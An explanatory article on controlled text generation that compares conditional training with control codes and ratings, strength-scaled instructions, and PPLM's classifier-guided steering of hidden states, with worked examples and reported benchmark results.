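# Controlling generated text: readable attributes, hidden-state steering and soft prompts compared

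## What does it mean to control generated text?

Controlled text generation means making a language model write text with a requested property, such as a cheerful tone, a legal topic or a vocabulary that a ten-year-old knows. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also require the text to stay fluent, helpful and varied. A developer can state the property in readable words or numbers, change the model's internal activations with the help of a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), or place trained vectors that correspond to no words in front of the input.

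### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

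p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Chatbots run on the same loop. Course notes from Calvin University explain that the operator's standing instructions, the earlier turns of a conversation and even the results of tool use are simply more text in one document, which the model continues from left to right. (Some language models, such as BERT, instead fill in hidden words from the context on both sides.)

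Between the input and the probabilities lie the hidden states. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on that position alone. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer ℓ computes

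h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes these steps in detail.

Each layer also stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token it has processed, so that attention can use them when processing later tokens. These count as hidden states too. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) pointed out that later predictions depend on the past only through the stored keys and values. Changing these vectors changes what the model writes next, even though the existing text stays the same. The paper describes small changes of this kind as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

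A frozen model is one whose weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed while somebody steers it. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) uses "frozen" in this sense for methods that intervene on activations during generation. A frozen model still produces different text when given a different prompt or when somebody makes a small change to its hidden states, which already vary with every input.

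### Attributes, strength and points of entry

An attribute is a property the text should have, such as topic, sentiment, formality or reading level. *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation* (Lorandi and Belz, 2023) illustrates sentiment with two sentences that differ only in their judgement of an office's upkeep, one describing it as clean and well maintained and the other as dirty and poorly maintained. Liang and colleagues separate attributes like this from "hard" requirements on form and wording, such as a length limit or a list of required keywords. A few lines of code can check whether a keyword appears, but formality is a matter of degree that a person or program has to judge.

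Strength is the number that sets how hard a method pushes towards an attribute. Dathathri and colleagues compare it to a knob: setting it to zero restores the original model, and turning it up strengthens the attribute but makes the text less fluent. An ordinary prompt has no such number, but adverbs can indicate strength instead. In the prompts used in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), "slightly" means a change of less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "much" means more than 0.5.

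Control can enter at five places:

| Place | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The tokens the model reads | A written instruction (hard prompt), or a control code, a label that also stood before texts of that kind in training |
| Input vectors | The vectors at the start of the input | A soft prompt, trained vectors with no words behind them |
| Hidden states | The vectors inside the layers | A push in the direction that makes an attribute classifier more confident |
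| Output probabilities | The chance of each next token | Multiplying each token's probability by a classifier's score |
| Weights | The model itself | Further training on texts that have the attribute |

These places of intervention overlap. Liang and colleagues list the method of Dathathri and colleagues among those that intervene on output probabilities, although it changes those probabilities by altering stored keys and values. A prompt also affects the output through the hidden states. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) analyse prompting as a form of hidden-state steering and find that it intervenes strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

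Changes to weights and changes to hidden states overlap as well, and here the algebra is short. Many steps inside a model multiply a vector h by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector b, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the controlled version of such a step as

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW) h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ are strengths. Fine-tuning, which means further training, can change both W and b. Adding a fixed steering vector to the hidden state is the same operation as changing b alone. So the table sorts methods by where the developer intervenes, and two methods in different rows may still do similar things to the computation.

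### Bayes' rule for control

Much of the field starts from one formula:

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(attribute | text) · p(text)

The left side is the goal, the probability of each text among texts that have the attribute. On the right, an ordinary language model already provides p(text), and a classifier estimates p(attribute | text). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be rescaled to sum to 1. The approach is appealing largely because it requires little extra training. Dathathri and colleagues paired a language model of 345 million parameters with classifiers of roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, and left the language model unchanged.

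Nobody can score every possible text. One could generate many texts and keep those that pass, but this wastes a great deal of work when the attribute is rare. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply the rule to one token at a time instead:

p(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ p(attribute | text so far + next token) · p(next token | text so far)

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", the requested attribute is positive sentiment, and the model has only three candidates for the next word.

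| Next word | Model's probability | Classifier's "positive" score | Product | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| awful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.56, gives the column for strength 1. For strength 2, the classifier's scores are squared before multiplying. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses an exponent above 1 in this way to push harder towards the attribute. At strength 0, every score becomes 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. At very high strength, "good" takes nearly all the probability, and the model writes the same sentence every time.

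Only strength 1 follows Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein could have strengthened the effect by multiplying their classifier's raw scores by a constant, but they chose not to because the result would no longer be the distribution defined by Bayes' rule. Even at strength 1, that distribution is only as accurate as the classifier.

The classifier should estimate the chance that the finished text will be positive, since the opening alone can mislead. "The soup was cold" sounds like a complaint, but the sentence may continue "as a gazpacho should be, and delicious". Yang and Klein therefore train their classifier on every opening stretch of each training text, giving each stretch the label of the whole text. In one of their samples on the topic of space, the system wrote "mysterious ship" even though "ship" was not on the list of space words, because the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which was.

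The same classifier can be used at more than one of the five places. In *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (2023), one version of the system uses the classifier's error to alter hidden states, and another uses its scores to reweight the 200 most likely next tokens. With prompts and control codes, the model estimates p(text | attribute) directly, without the multiplication.

### Measuring the result

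Control accuracy is the share of generated texts that an evaluator, usually a separate classifier, judges to have the requested attribute. If someone requests 200 positive reviews and the classifier labels 170 of them positive, control accuracy is 85%.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the evaluator. When Dathathri and colleagues tested text from GPT-2 with no steering, an outside sentiment classifier found the target sentiment in 52.2% of samples, while human annotators found it in 19.3%. The annotators could answer "neither", but a two-way classifier must choose positive or negative, so a score near 50% on such a test means no control. Scores also vary between classifiers. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran three sentiment classifiers over the same GeDi outputs, got 95%,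 97.6% and 81%, and averaged the three.

When a request specifies two attributes, averaging their accuracies doesn't show how many texts have both. One system in the same study reached 85.5% on sentiment and 64.9% on topic, an average of about 75%, but only 53.9% of its texts had both requested attributes.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and researchers use it as a rough sign of fluency. For a text of n tokens,

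perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · ln p(text))

If the scoring model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, but not always better text. Yang and Klein found an average perplexity of 334 for Shakespeare's own endings to his sonnets, against 44 for endings written by GPT-2. They attributed the gap to the scoring model, which was meant for more modern English. Some researchers prefer SLOR, a score that adjusts for word rarity so that a fluent sentence is penalized less for unusual vocabulary.

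Perplexity can also be misleadingly low, because repetitive text is easy to predict. *RangeSWA* (2026) therefore evaluates text using perplexity together with measures of repetition and word variety.

That variety is usually called diversity. Its most common measure, Distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of words or sequences, depending on the paper. "The food was good and the food was cheap" has nine words, six of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.67. *C³TG* (2025) reports the measure for single words, pairs and triples. Larger samples repeat more words and score lower, so comparisons should use equal amounts of text.

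A text can do well on all of these measures and still be useless. For example, a model asked for a restaurant review might return a fluent Python script for collecting restaurant data. Xu and colleagues separate preference, the model's tendency towards the attribute, from utility, its ability to produce a coherent answer to the task.

### Transparency, flexibility and control

A method's control is how reliably it produces text that has the requested attribute, to the requested degree, without losing quality. Its flexibility is how easily it can be adapted to new attributes, combinations of attributes, degrees and models. Its transparency is how well a person can read what was requested and predict its effect.

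A method can have some of these properties without the others. A model might follow fifty fixed labels perfectly but need retraining to add another, which would be good control with little flexibility. A trained vector might make every text formal even though no one can read the vector. A plain English instruction is easy to read, but it provides no control if it doesn't affect the output.

Transparency depends on whether a person can read the request and whether the request predicts the effect. Anyone can read "write a story with formality 0.3". *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested requests like this, with values from 0 to 1, by scoring the stories with a formality classifier. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality. The set-up matters a good deal, since a smaller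 Qwen model had a median error of 0.09 when given five examples in the prompt and several rounds of feedback.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three properties that a user might assume. An output is reachable if some request produces it from a given starting point. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting point. It is calibrated if its output matches the requested value. A model might be able to write at every level of formality but still produce text with a formality of 0.6 when the request is for 0.3.

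Predictions can also fail on attributes the user never mentioned. Chang and colleagues place each text in a space whose axes are reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, all scaled from 0 to 1. A request is an arrow from the original text to the desired one. The part of the error along the arrow is miscalibration, meaning too much or too little of what the user wanted, and the part at right angles to it is a side effect.

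Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 with everything else unchanged, and the rewrite raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. Miscalibration is the missing 0.1 divided by the requested 0.4, or 0.25. The side-effect score is the unwanted 0.3 change in formality divided by the total distance the text moved, √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, or about 0.71. This is close to the median of 0.718 that Chang and colleagues measured when they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, to change three attributes at a time.

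Conversely, engineers who had tried an unreadable vector on thousands of inputs might predict its effect very well without knowing what any number in it means.

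## How does a model learn to follow readable attributes?

A developer can train the language model on labelled text instead of using the classifier in Bayes' rule, so that the model itself estimates p(text | attribute). In this method, called conditional training, the developer labels every training text with its attributes, puts the labels in front of the text, and trains the model on ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, a user writes the labels they want and the model continues from there.

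A restaurant review might enter training as "formality: high, sentiment: negative", followed by the review. The loss, the number that training drives down, is the usual one except that every prediction can also draw on the label c:

loss = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

Nothing in the formula forces the model to use the label. It comes to rely on the label only because doing so improves its predictions. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source f from the text so far:

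p(next token | text so far) = Σ_f p(next token | text so far, f) · p(f | text so far)

A few chatty sentences are enough to shift the last factor towards Reddit, which shifts the output too. Giving the source as a label removes that factor.

By the same reasoning, a label will be weak when the text so far already makes the source obvious, because the label then adds no information and training does not reward the model for using it. Castillo and colleagues therefore splice their training documents so that each passage is harder to guess from the one before, which makes the labels more useful.

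### CTRL: labels that come with the text

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of labelled text. The labels, which they called control codes, came from the text's sources, so nobody had to write them. Amazon reviews got the code "Reviews", Project Gutenberg got "Books", and individual Reddit forums got codes such as "Horror" and "Legal". They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the start of each one.

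The code changed how the model continued the same opening words. After "A knife", the code "Horror" led to a scream and a spider, while "Reviews" led to "is a tool and this one does the job well" and a rating of 4.0. Codes could also follow one another. "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, while a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

Many of the web documents began with their own URL, so URLs also worked as codes, even when they were invented. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN URLs about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the URL had a date in 2007, Obama and Cameron when it had 2014, and Trump and May when it had 2018. Some combinations of codes worked even though the training data did not contain them. For example, the code for a dieting forum followed by translation labels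 produced alternating English and German sentences about losing weight.

Since the model estimates p(text | code), Bayes' rule can also turn it around to rank the likely sources of a given text:

p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) · p(code)

Forums on fitness, weight loss and the keto diet ranked highest as sources for "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean". But the ranking is fragile. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top source from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

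Keskar and colleagues demonstrated all this with selected samples and did not count how often a code failed.

### SteerLM: ratings from 0 to 9

Source names are free, but no website is called "helpful, slightly funny and not at all toxic". Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced them with numeric ratings of seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. A label looks like "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", continued for the other four. The ratings came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of 48,800 conversations. Training went as follows:

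1. Train a model to read a prompt and a response and predict the seven ratings.
2. Use this predictor to rate the Open Assistant responses afresh, along with 348,600 conversations that had no such ratings.
3. Fine-tune a second model to write each response, given the prompt and the ratings.
4. Generate new responses with quality set to 9, have the predictor rate them, and fine-tune once more on the results.

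In step 4, the model trains on each response labelled with the ratings the predictor gave it, which may differ from the ratings requested. If a request for humour 9 yields a response that the predictor rates 4, the model learns from it as an example of humour 4.

SteerLM can learn from poor responses because it keeps them under a low rating, whereas ordinary fine-tuning either imitates them or throws them away. Dong and colleagues tested versions of a 43-billion-parameter model on 80 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge and expressing scores as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's. Fine-tuning without ratings reached 79.7%, and adding human ratings raised this to 96.2%. Later, replacing the human ratings with predicted ones increased the score further, from 98.1% to 102.7%, probably because human annotators differ in how strict they are. Some of the final model's lead over its rivals may come from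 length, since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and the model's averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5.

As a dial, the ratings worked unevenly. On 100 provocative prompts, an outside classifier gave these average toxicity scores:

| Toxicity requested | Toxicity measured |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The values were in the right order, but the first three points on the scale had more effect than the remaining six. The effect of a given value also depended on the prompt. When asked for a joke with humour set to 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any, and at 9 it told one. When asked about a good way to spend a day, it added a cheeky remark already at 6.

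*HelpSteer2* (2024) traces part of the problem to the training method, which never explicitly checks that a response matches the ratings in its label. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses to each request and trains the model towards the distribution that a rating model implies through Bayes' rule, so it uses a classifier again, but only during training. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a worse failure, in which its SteerLM model drifted far from its starting model and reached a very large perplexity on dialogue. That model was a re-implementation with different training steps, so the result may not apply to the original.

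### Controlling dozens of measured attributes

Some attributes, such as humour, need a rater, but a program can measure others, such as the number of nouns. Nguyen, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Objective Linguistic Control of Large Language Models*, took 14 measurements of the second kind from a linguistic toolkit, including the number of words, nouns, verbs and adjectives, the variety of each, reading ease and reading time. Their method, MCTune, measures the responses in an existing instruction dataset and appends the values to the prompts as tags.

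In one example, the task is to rearrange "quickly the brown fox jumped", with tags for six words, one noun and a reading ease of 102.05. The target response, "The brown fox jumped quickly.", has only five words, so the toolkit evidently counts the full stop as a word. The meaning of a readable label therefore depends on how the program measures it, which is not always how a reader would assume.

Each training example had one to five tags, chosen at random, because a real user may care about only a few. After fine-tuning on about 45,000 examples, Llama 2 7B came closer to the requested values than both the same model fine-tuned without tags and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to write long answers regardless of the tags. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, which helped the fine-tuned models.

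Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *LingGen*, extended the approach to 40 attributes. Their list covers:

- **Vocabulary:** total, unique and rare words, the share of words that are unique, and the age at which people typically learn the words
- **Sentence structure:** sentences, clauses, dependent clauses and complex noun phrases
- **Length:** characters, words per sentence, syllables per sentence and reading time
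- **Word types:** nouns, numerals, conjunctions, and names of places, laws or sums of money
- **Readability:** the Automated Readability Index, a formula for text difficulty

LingGen lets the user set attributes as readable numbers, but passes them to the model as a vector that people can't read instead of writing them into the prompt. A small encoder network turns each number into a vector, adds a second vector that identifies the attribute, and combines the results into one vector. The system adds this vector to the embedding of the token that marks the start of the text, and attention carries the information to later tokens.

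To let users leave attributes unset, Elgaar and Amiri hide some of them in every training example. The encoder ignores hidden attributes entirely, so at use an unset attribute is simply a hidden one. The proportion hidden, x, varies from example to example according to a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large values are rare but still occur:

p(x) = b / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) · 1 / (x + 1)ᵇ⁺¹, for x between 0 and 1

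With the chosen setting, b = 5, about three-quarters of the examples hide no more than 30% of the attributes, and about one in ten hides more than half. The model therefore trains mostly on requests that specify most attributes, with some that specify few. This gave an error of 0.90, compared with 1.01 when nothing was hidden and 1.13 when a fixed 30% was hidden. Where the vector was added mattered more. Adding it to every token instead of the first raised the error to 3.52 and perplexity to more than 700.

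The errors below are mean squared errors, computed after rescaling each attribute to a variance of 1. The squared difference between two unrelated texts then averages 2 per attribute, so an error near 2 means no control.

| Method | 1 attribute | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with written instructions | 4.22 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.36 | 3.11 |
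| MCTune on Llama 2 7B | 3.15 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 2.51 |
| PTG, a learned vector placed before the text | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| LingGen | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

LingGen, built on a model of only 350 million parameters, roughly halves the error of an uncontrolled model. PTG beats it when the user sets all 40 attributes, so LingGen's advantage is in requests that set only some of them. Squared errors give a few large misses a lot of weight, which makes the prompted Llama model look worse than it was on some attributes. Llama missed the requested word count by 10.4 words on average, compared with 14.1 for no control and 1.8 for LingGen.

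Structure is harder to control than length. When the request was for two sentences containing three dependent clauses, LingGen produced two sentences about *The Vampire Diaries* with no dependent clauses. An output can also score perfectly and still be useless. For example, when the request was for no rare words and no repeated ones, the prompted Llama model produced "cat the dog".

Training LingGen took 18 hours on a single GPU. In the same study, training MCTune took 216 GPU hours because it needs a long prompt that defines every tag.

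### What else a label brings with it

CTRL's date codes changed the people in the story because dates and presidents go together in the training data. There the association was useful. The same mechanism operates when nobody wants it, as in this invented set of 2,000 training reviews:

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Informal | 400 | 600 | 40% |
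| All | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |

Suppose the developer labels only formality. Next-token training teaches the model to generate the kinds of text that follow each label in the training data, in the same proportions. A request for "formal" therefore produces positive reviews about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a model without labels. Switching from "informal" to "formal" doubles the share of positive reviews, although the user never mentioned sentiment. The model has learned p(text | formal) correctly, because formal reviews in the training data are more often positive.

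One remedy is to label the second attribute as well. A user can then ask for "formal, negative", which the model has learned from 200 reviews. Someone who wants formal reviews with the original mix of opinions can draw the sentiment label at random, with a 60% chance of "positive".

Another option is to reweight the training data. Counting each formal negative review twice and each formal positive review as 0.75 gives weighted totals of 600 positive and 400 negative formal reviews. Weighting informal positive reviews by 1.5 and informal negative ones by two-thirds gives the same totals, so formality no longer predicts sentiment. But the data still contains only 200 formal negative reviews, and if it had contained none, reweighting could not have created any.

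Developers have mostly chosen to add labels. Raters and reward models tend to score long answers higher, so a model trained on a single quality score also learns to write long answers. Nguyen and colleagues give length its own tag, so a user can ask for a short answer directly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected separate ratings for several aspects of helpfulness, partly so that models would be less likely to favor an answer just for being long. Castillo and colleagues let a label mark a feature as present, absent or unspecified, so a user who knows that an unwanted feature tends to accompany the one they request can mark it as absent.

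These methods all work only for correlations that somebody has noticed and labelled. For example, formal reviews may also describe more expensive restaurants, and a sentiment label does not remove that correlation.

Some links between attributes come from the language itself. Elgaar and Amiri generated 16,000 texts, setting a random 20 of the 40 attributes for each, and checked how setting one attribute changed the error on another. Fixing the number of sentences improved control of words per sentence, because the number of sentences is the denominator of that ratio. Asking for a particular share of unique words made total length harder to control, because longer texts have to repeat more words. Rebalancing the data can't remove that kind of conflict. For complex styles, Elgaar and Amiri suggest setting several related attributes together and relaxing some of them when they clash.

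### Plain instructions, with a strength added

Chat models can follow attributes that their developers never listed. The developers fine-tuned them on pairs of instructions and responses, which is conditional training with the instruction in place of the control code. An instruction such as "Write a formal, negative review" uses words the model has already learned, so developers don't need to define labels for formality or sentiment.

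Ordinary language may even work better than a structured list for naming an attribute. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the same 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations that expressed particular concepts. One version received the concept as an instruction, and the other received a SteerLM-style list of features with levels. Their own purpose-built model steered less strongly than the instruction version but more strongly than the list version, although they think the comparison favoured instructions.

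Degree is where instructions fall short. One participant in a user study wanted a text cut to half its length and got a fifth, and could only add adverbs and try again. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, who ran that study, give instructions the missing number. Their system computes the next-token probabilities twice, with and without the phrase that names the attribute, and scales the difference:

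ln p_λ(token) = ln p(token | without) + λ · [ln p(token | with) − ln p(token | without)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, λ = 1 is the ordinary prompt, and larger values exaggerate whatever the phrase changed. Suppose the text so far is again "The soup was" and the phrase is "be positive". After rescaling so that each column sums to 1, the probabilities might be:

| Next word | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
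|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| awful | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

This method is closely related to Yang and Klein's classifier method. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(token | with) / p(token | without) is proportional to the probability of the attribute given the token, so the language model serves as its own classifier and λ is the exponent on its score. The method needs no training, but it must read and change the model's probabilities, and it runs the model more often. With several attributes, it adds their scaled differences, which takes two passes per token plus one for each attribute.

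In the interface, a user highlights a word such as "funny" and turns it into a slider from 0 to 3. Yes-or-no requests become switches. Choices and counts, such as the audience or the number of paragraphs, replace words in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with 100 writing prompts and 35 style dimensions, setting one, two or three dimensions at a time. They compared it with putting a number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". A language model then rated the intensity of each attribute from 1 to 7. The slope is the average rise in rated intensity for each one-step increase in the requested intensity, so perfect calibration gives a slope of 1.

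| Attributes set at once | Number in the prompt | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All tests | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The method had the steeper slope on 30 of the 35 dimensions. The slope rose from 0.17 to 0.81 for anger but fell from 0.34 to 0.10 for friendliness. For generosity it was slightly negative, so raising the setting did not make the text more generous.

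These slopes don't quite describe the slider that users get. The test spread λ from −10 to 10 over the seven levels, with the unsteered model in the middle, and the effect levelled off at around 3.3. The slider covers only 0 to 3, which is less than one step in the test, and leaves out the negative values that suppress an attribute. The judge rated only intensity, so the slopes also don't show whether the text stayed fluent at the extremes.

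In the user study, 12 participants tried to reproduce target texts with the sliders and with an ordinary chat interface running the same model. Their results met an average of 3.61 of 4 target properties with the sliders and 3.31 with chat. On a 7-point scale, they rated their sense of control at 6.25 with the sliders and 4.08 with chat, and transparency at 6.17 and 3.08. The full system also suggested attributes, kept a map of earlier versions and highlighted the words that each slider had made more or less likely, so these gains can't be attributed to the strength setting alone. Eight of the 12 participants still preferred plain prompting for simple tasks.

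The highlights matter for transparency because they indicate what a slider will do next. When the researchers moved a slider, the probability of a highlighted word changed in the indicated direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for words without a highlight. For words marked as discouraged, it was only 58%.

Correlated attributes remain a problem because the difference between the two predictions contains everything the model associates with "formal", and a higher λ amplifies all of it. Zhang and colleagues accept that qualities such as "funny" and "professional" can't be fully separated, and that a slider's meaning depends on the context.

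### Labels, lists and ranges

Most of the work in conditional training happens before anyone uses the model. CTRL's labels came from the sources and web addresses of its training text, so they needed no annotation but covered only what those record. SteerLM needed tens of thousands of human-rated conversations to train its predictor, and then full fine-tuning on a cluster of 128 GPUs. Castillo and colleagues labelled their pretraining text automatically with another language model. They reused a small dataset nearly ten times to save money, and estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

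The list of attributes is fixed after training. Adding one to LingGen means writing a program to measure it and training again. Adding one to a pretrained model takes even more work, so Castillo and colleagues tried to make the list broad enough from the start. They started from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites another model's hidden states as a few active features out of many, and reduced its 65,536 features to 844 units with descriptions in plain English. Users can then build new requests from existing units.

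Finding the right units is hard. Castillo and colleagues compared combinations of units chosen from a one-sentence description with combinations fitted to example texts, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same direction. Choosing units by matching the sentence to their descriptions scored 0.03. A small trained correction raised the score to 0.41 on new concepts, which is still far from a match.

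Another limit of numeric labels is that a user can request values that no training text had. Some of these are impossible, such as more unique words than total words, and Nguyen and colleagues filtered them out of their tests. Their hardest test typically shifted the requested values by 0.3 standard deviations from those of a real response, so it reveals little about larger shifts. In LingGen, a user could request 1,000 words and the encoder would turn that number into a vector like any other, but no training text was longer than 100 tokens.

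## How does classifier feedback steer hidden states?

To control an attribute that no training label covered, a developer can train a small classifier on the language model's hidden states without changing the model itself. The classifier's score estimates how well the text so far matches the attribute. The score's gradient shows how quickly the score changes as each number in the hidden states changes, and therefore which way to adjust those numbers to raise it. Dathathri and colleagues called their 2019 version the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) because a user can combine any such classifier with an existing model.

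### PPLM, token by token

PPLM works with two kinds of attribute score. For sentiment, it uses a single-layer classifier trained on movie reviews, which reads the average of the model's final-layer vectors. For topics there is no classifier to train. The user supplies a list of words, and the score is the log of the total probability that the model gives them as the next token:

log p(topic | text) = log Σ p(wᵢ)

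To write one token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. Run the language model on the text so far, which produces next-token probabilities and the stored keys and values, H.
2. Compute the attribute score, log p(a | H).
3. Work backwards through the model to find the gradient of the score with respect to H, and move H a small distance along it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, three times for topics and ten times for sentiment.
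5. Run the model with the changed keys and values, and draw the next token from the new probabilities.

In step 2, the sentiment classifier has to score the text including its next token, but gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a token. PPLM therefore feeds the model an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, in place of the next token.

If ΔH is the total change so far, starting from zero, the update in step 3 is

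ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, calculated separately for each layer, and α is the strength. When γ = 1, as in the sentiment tests, every step has length α however steep the score is. Ten steps of 0.03 can therefore move a layer's keys and values by at most 0.3.

With a word list, this scaling would push equally hard at every token, although a word like "laboratory" belongs in only a few places in a text about science. Dathathri and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by the largest one so far in the text, so the push is weaker where a listed word is unlikely anyway. They also found that topic-controlled text was more fluent when they changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens.

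Changing the hidden states affects more than the listed words. In a sample steered towards science, the model wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", the first word from the list to appear.

### Why a higher score can mean worse text

The classifier learned from hidden states that real text produced. Its gradient can lead to states that no text has produced, where the classifier's score is still high but the language model writes badly. Researchers have used the same weakness in image classifiers to make meaningless patterns that the classifiers label with near certainty.

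PPLM has two safeguards against this. One is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the changed next-token probabilities are from the original ones and is zero when they are identical. PPLM adds the penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to the score before computing the gradient. The other safeguard mixes the two sets of probabilities after the update:

p_final(token) ∝ p_changed(token)^μ · p_original(token)^(1−μ)

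Dathathri and colleagues set μ between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose μ = 0.9 and steering has raised an odd word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5, while a sensible word's has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. The odd word gets a weight of 0.5^0.9 × 0.0001^0.1 ≈ 0.21 and the sensible one 0.3^0.9 × 0.4^0.1 ≈ 0.31, so the sensible word is now more likely.

Even with both safeguards on, steering too strongly can make the text repetitive. The researchers steered a text beginning "The potato" towards science at increasing strengths. At 0.04, the model still wrote full sentences about potatoes and electrons. At 0.05, it wrote one sentence and then kept repeating the word "experiment". That word is on the science list, so the text presumably still got a high topic score. In another sample, stopping the updates after 20 tokens prevented the repetition.

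### What PPLM achieved, and at what cost

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, using 420 texts per version for topics and 90 for sentiment. To separate the effect of steering from the effect of selection, they also had the attribute model pick the best samples from batches of ten, with and without steering. Human annotators gave these results, with fluency on a scale from 1 to 5:

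| Version | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Selection only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering and selection | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the gain came from steering. GPT-2 seldom writes about subjects such as the military on its own, so choosing among ten samples helps little. For sentiment, selection alone worked as well as steering alone and left the text more fluent. Steering reduced the human fluency rating in the sentiment test from 3.54 to 2.79, but perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 without steering to 41.8 with it.

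In direct comparisons, the full PPLM method did about as well as CTRL, a conditionally trained model more than four times the size of the one PPLM steers. Annotators judged 56% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, compared with 50% of CTRL's. They found the right sentiment in 70% of PPLM's texts and 77% of CTRL's.

PPLM could also steer text away from an attribute by reversing the gradient. Certain nonsense strings made GPT-2 write toxic text in an average of 63.6% of samples, and steering away from toxicity with a classifier cut this to 4.6%. The effect on ordinary openings was less clear. Among three openings that named an ethnic or religious group, the share of toxic samples fell from 10% to 6% for one and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

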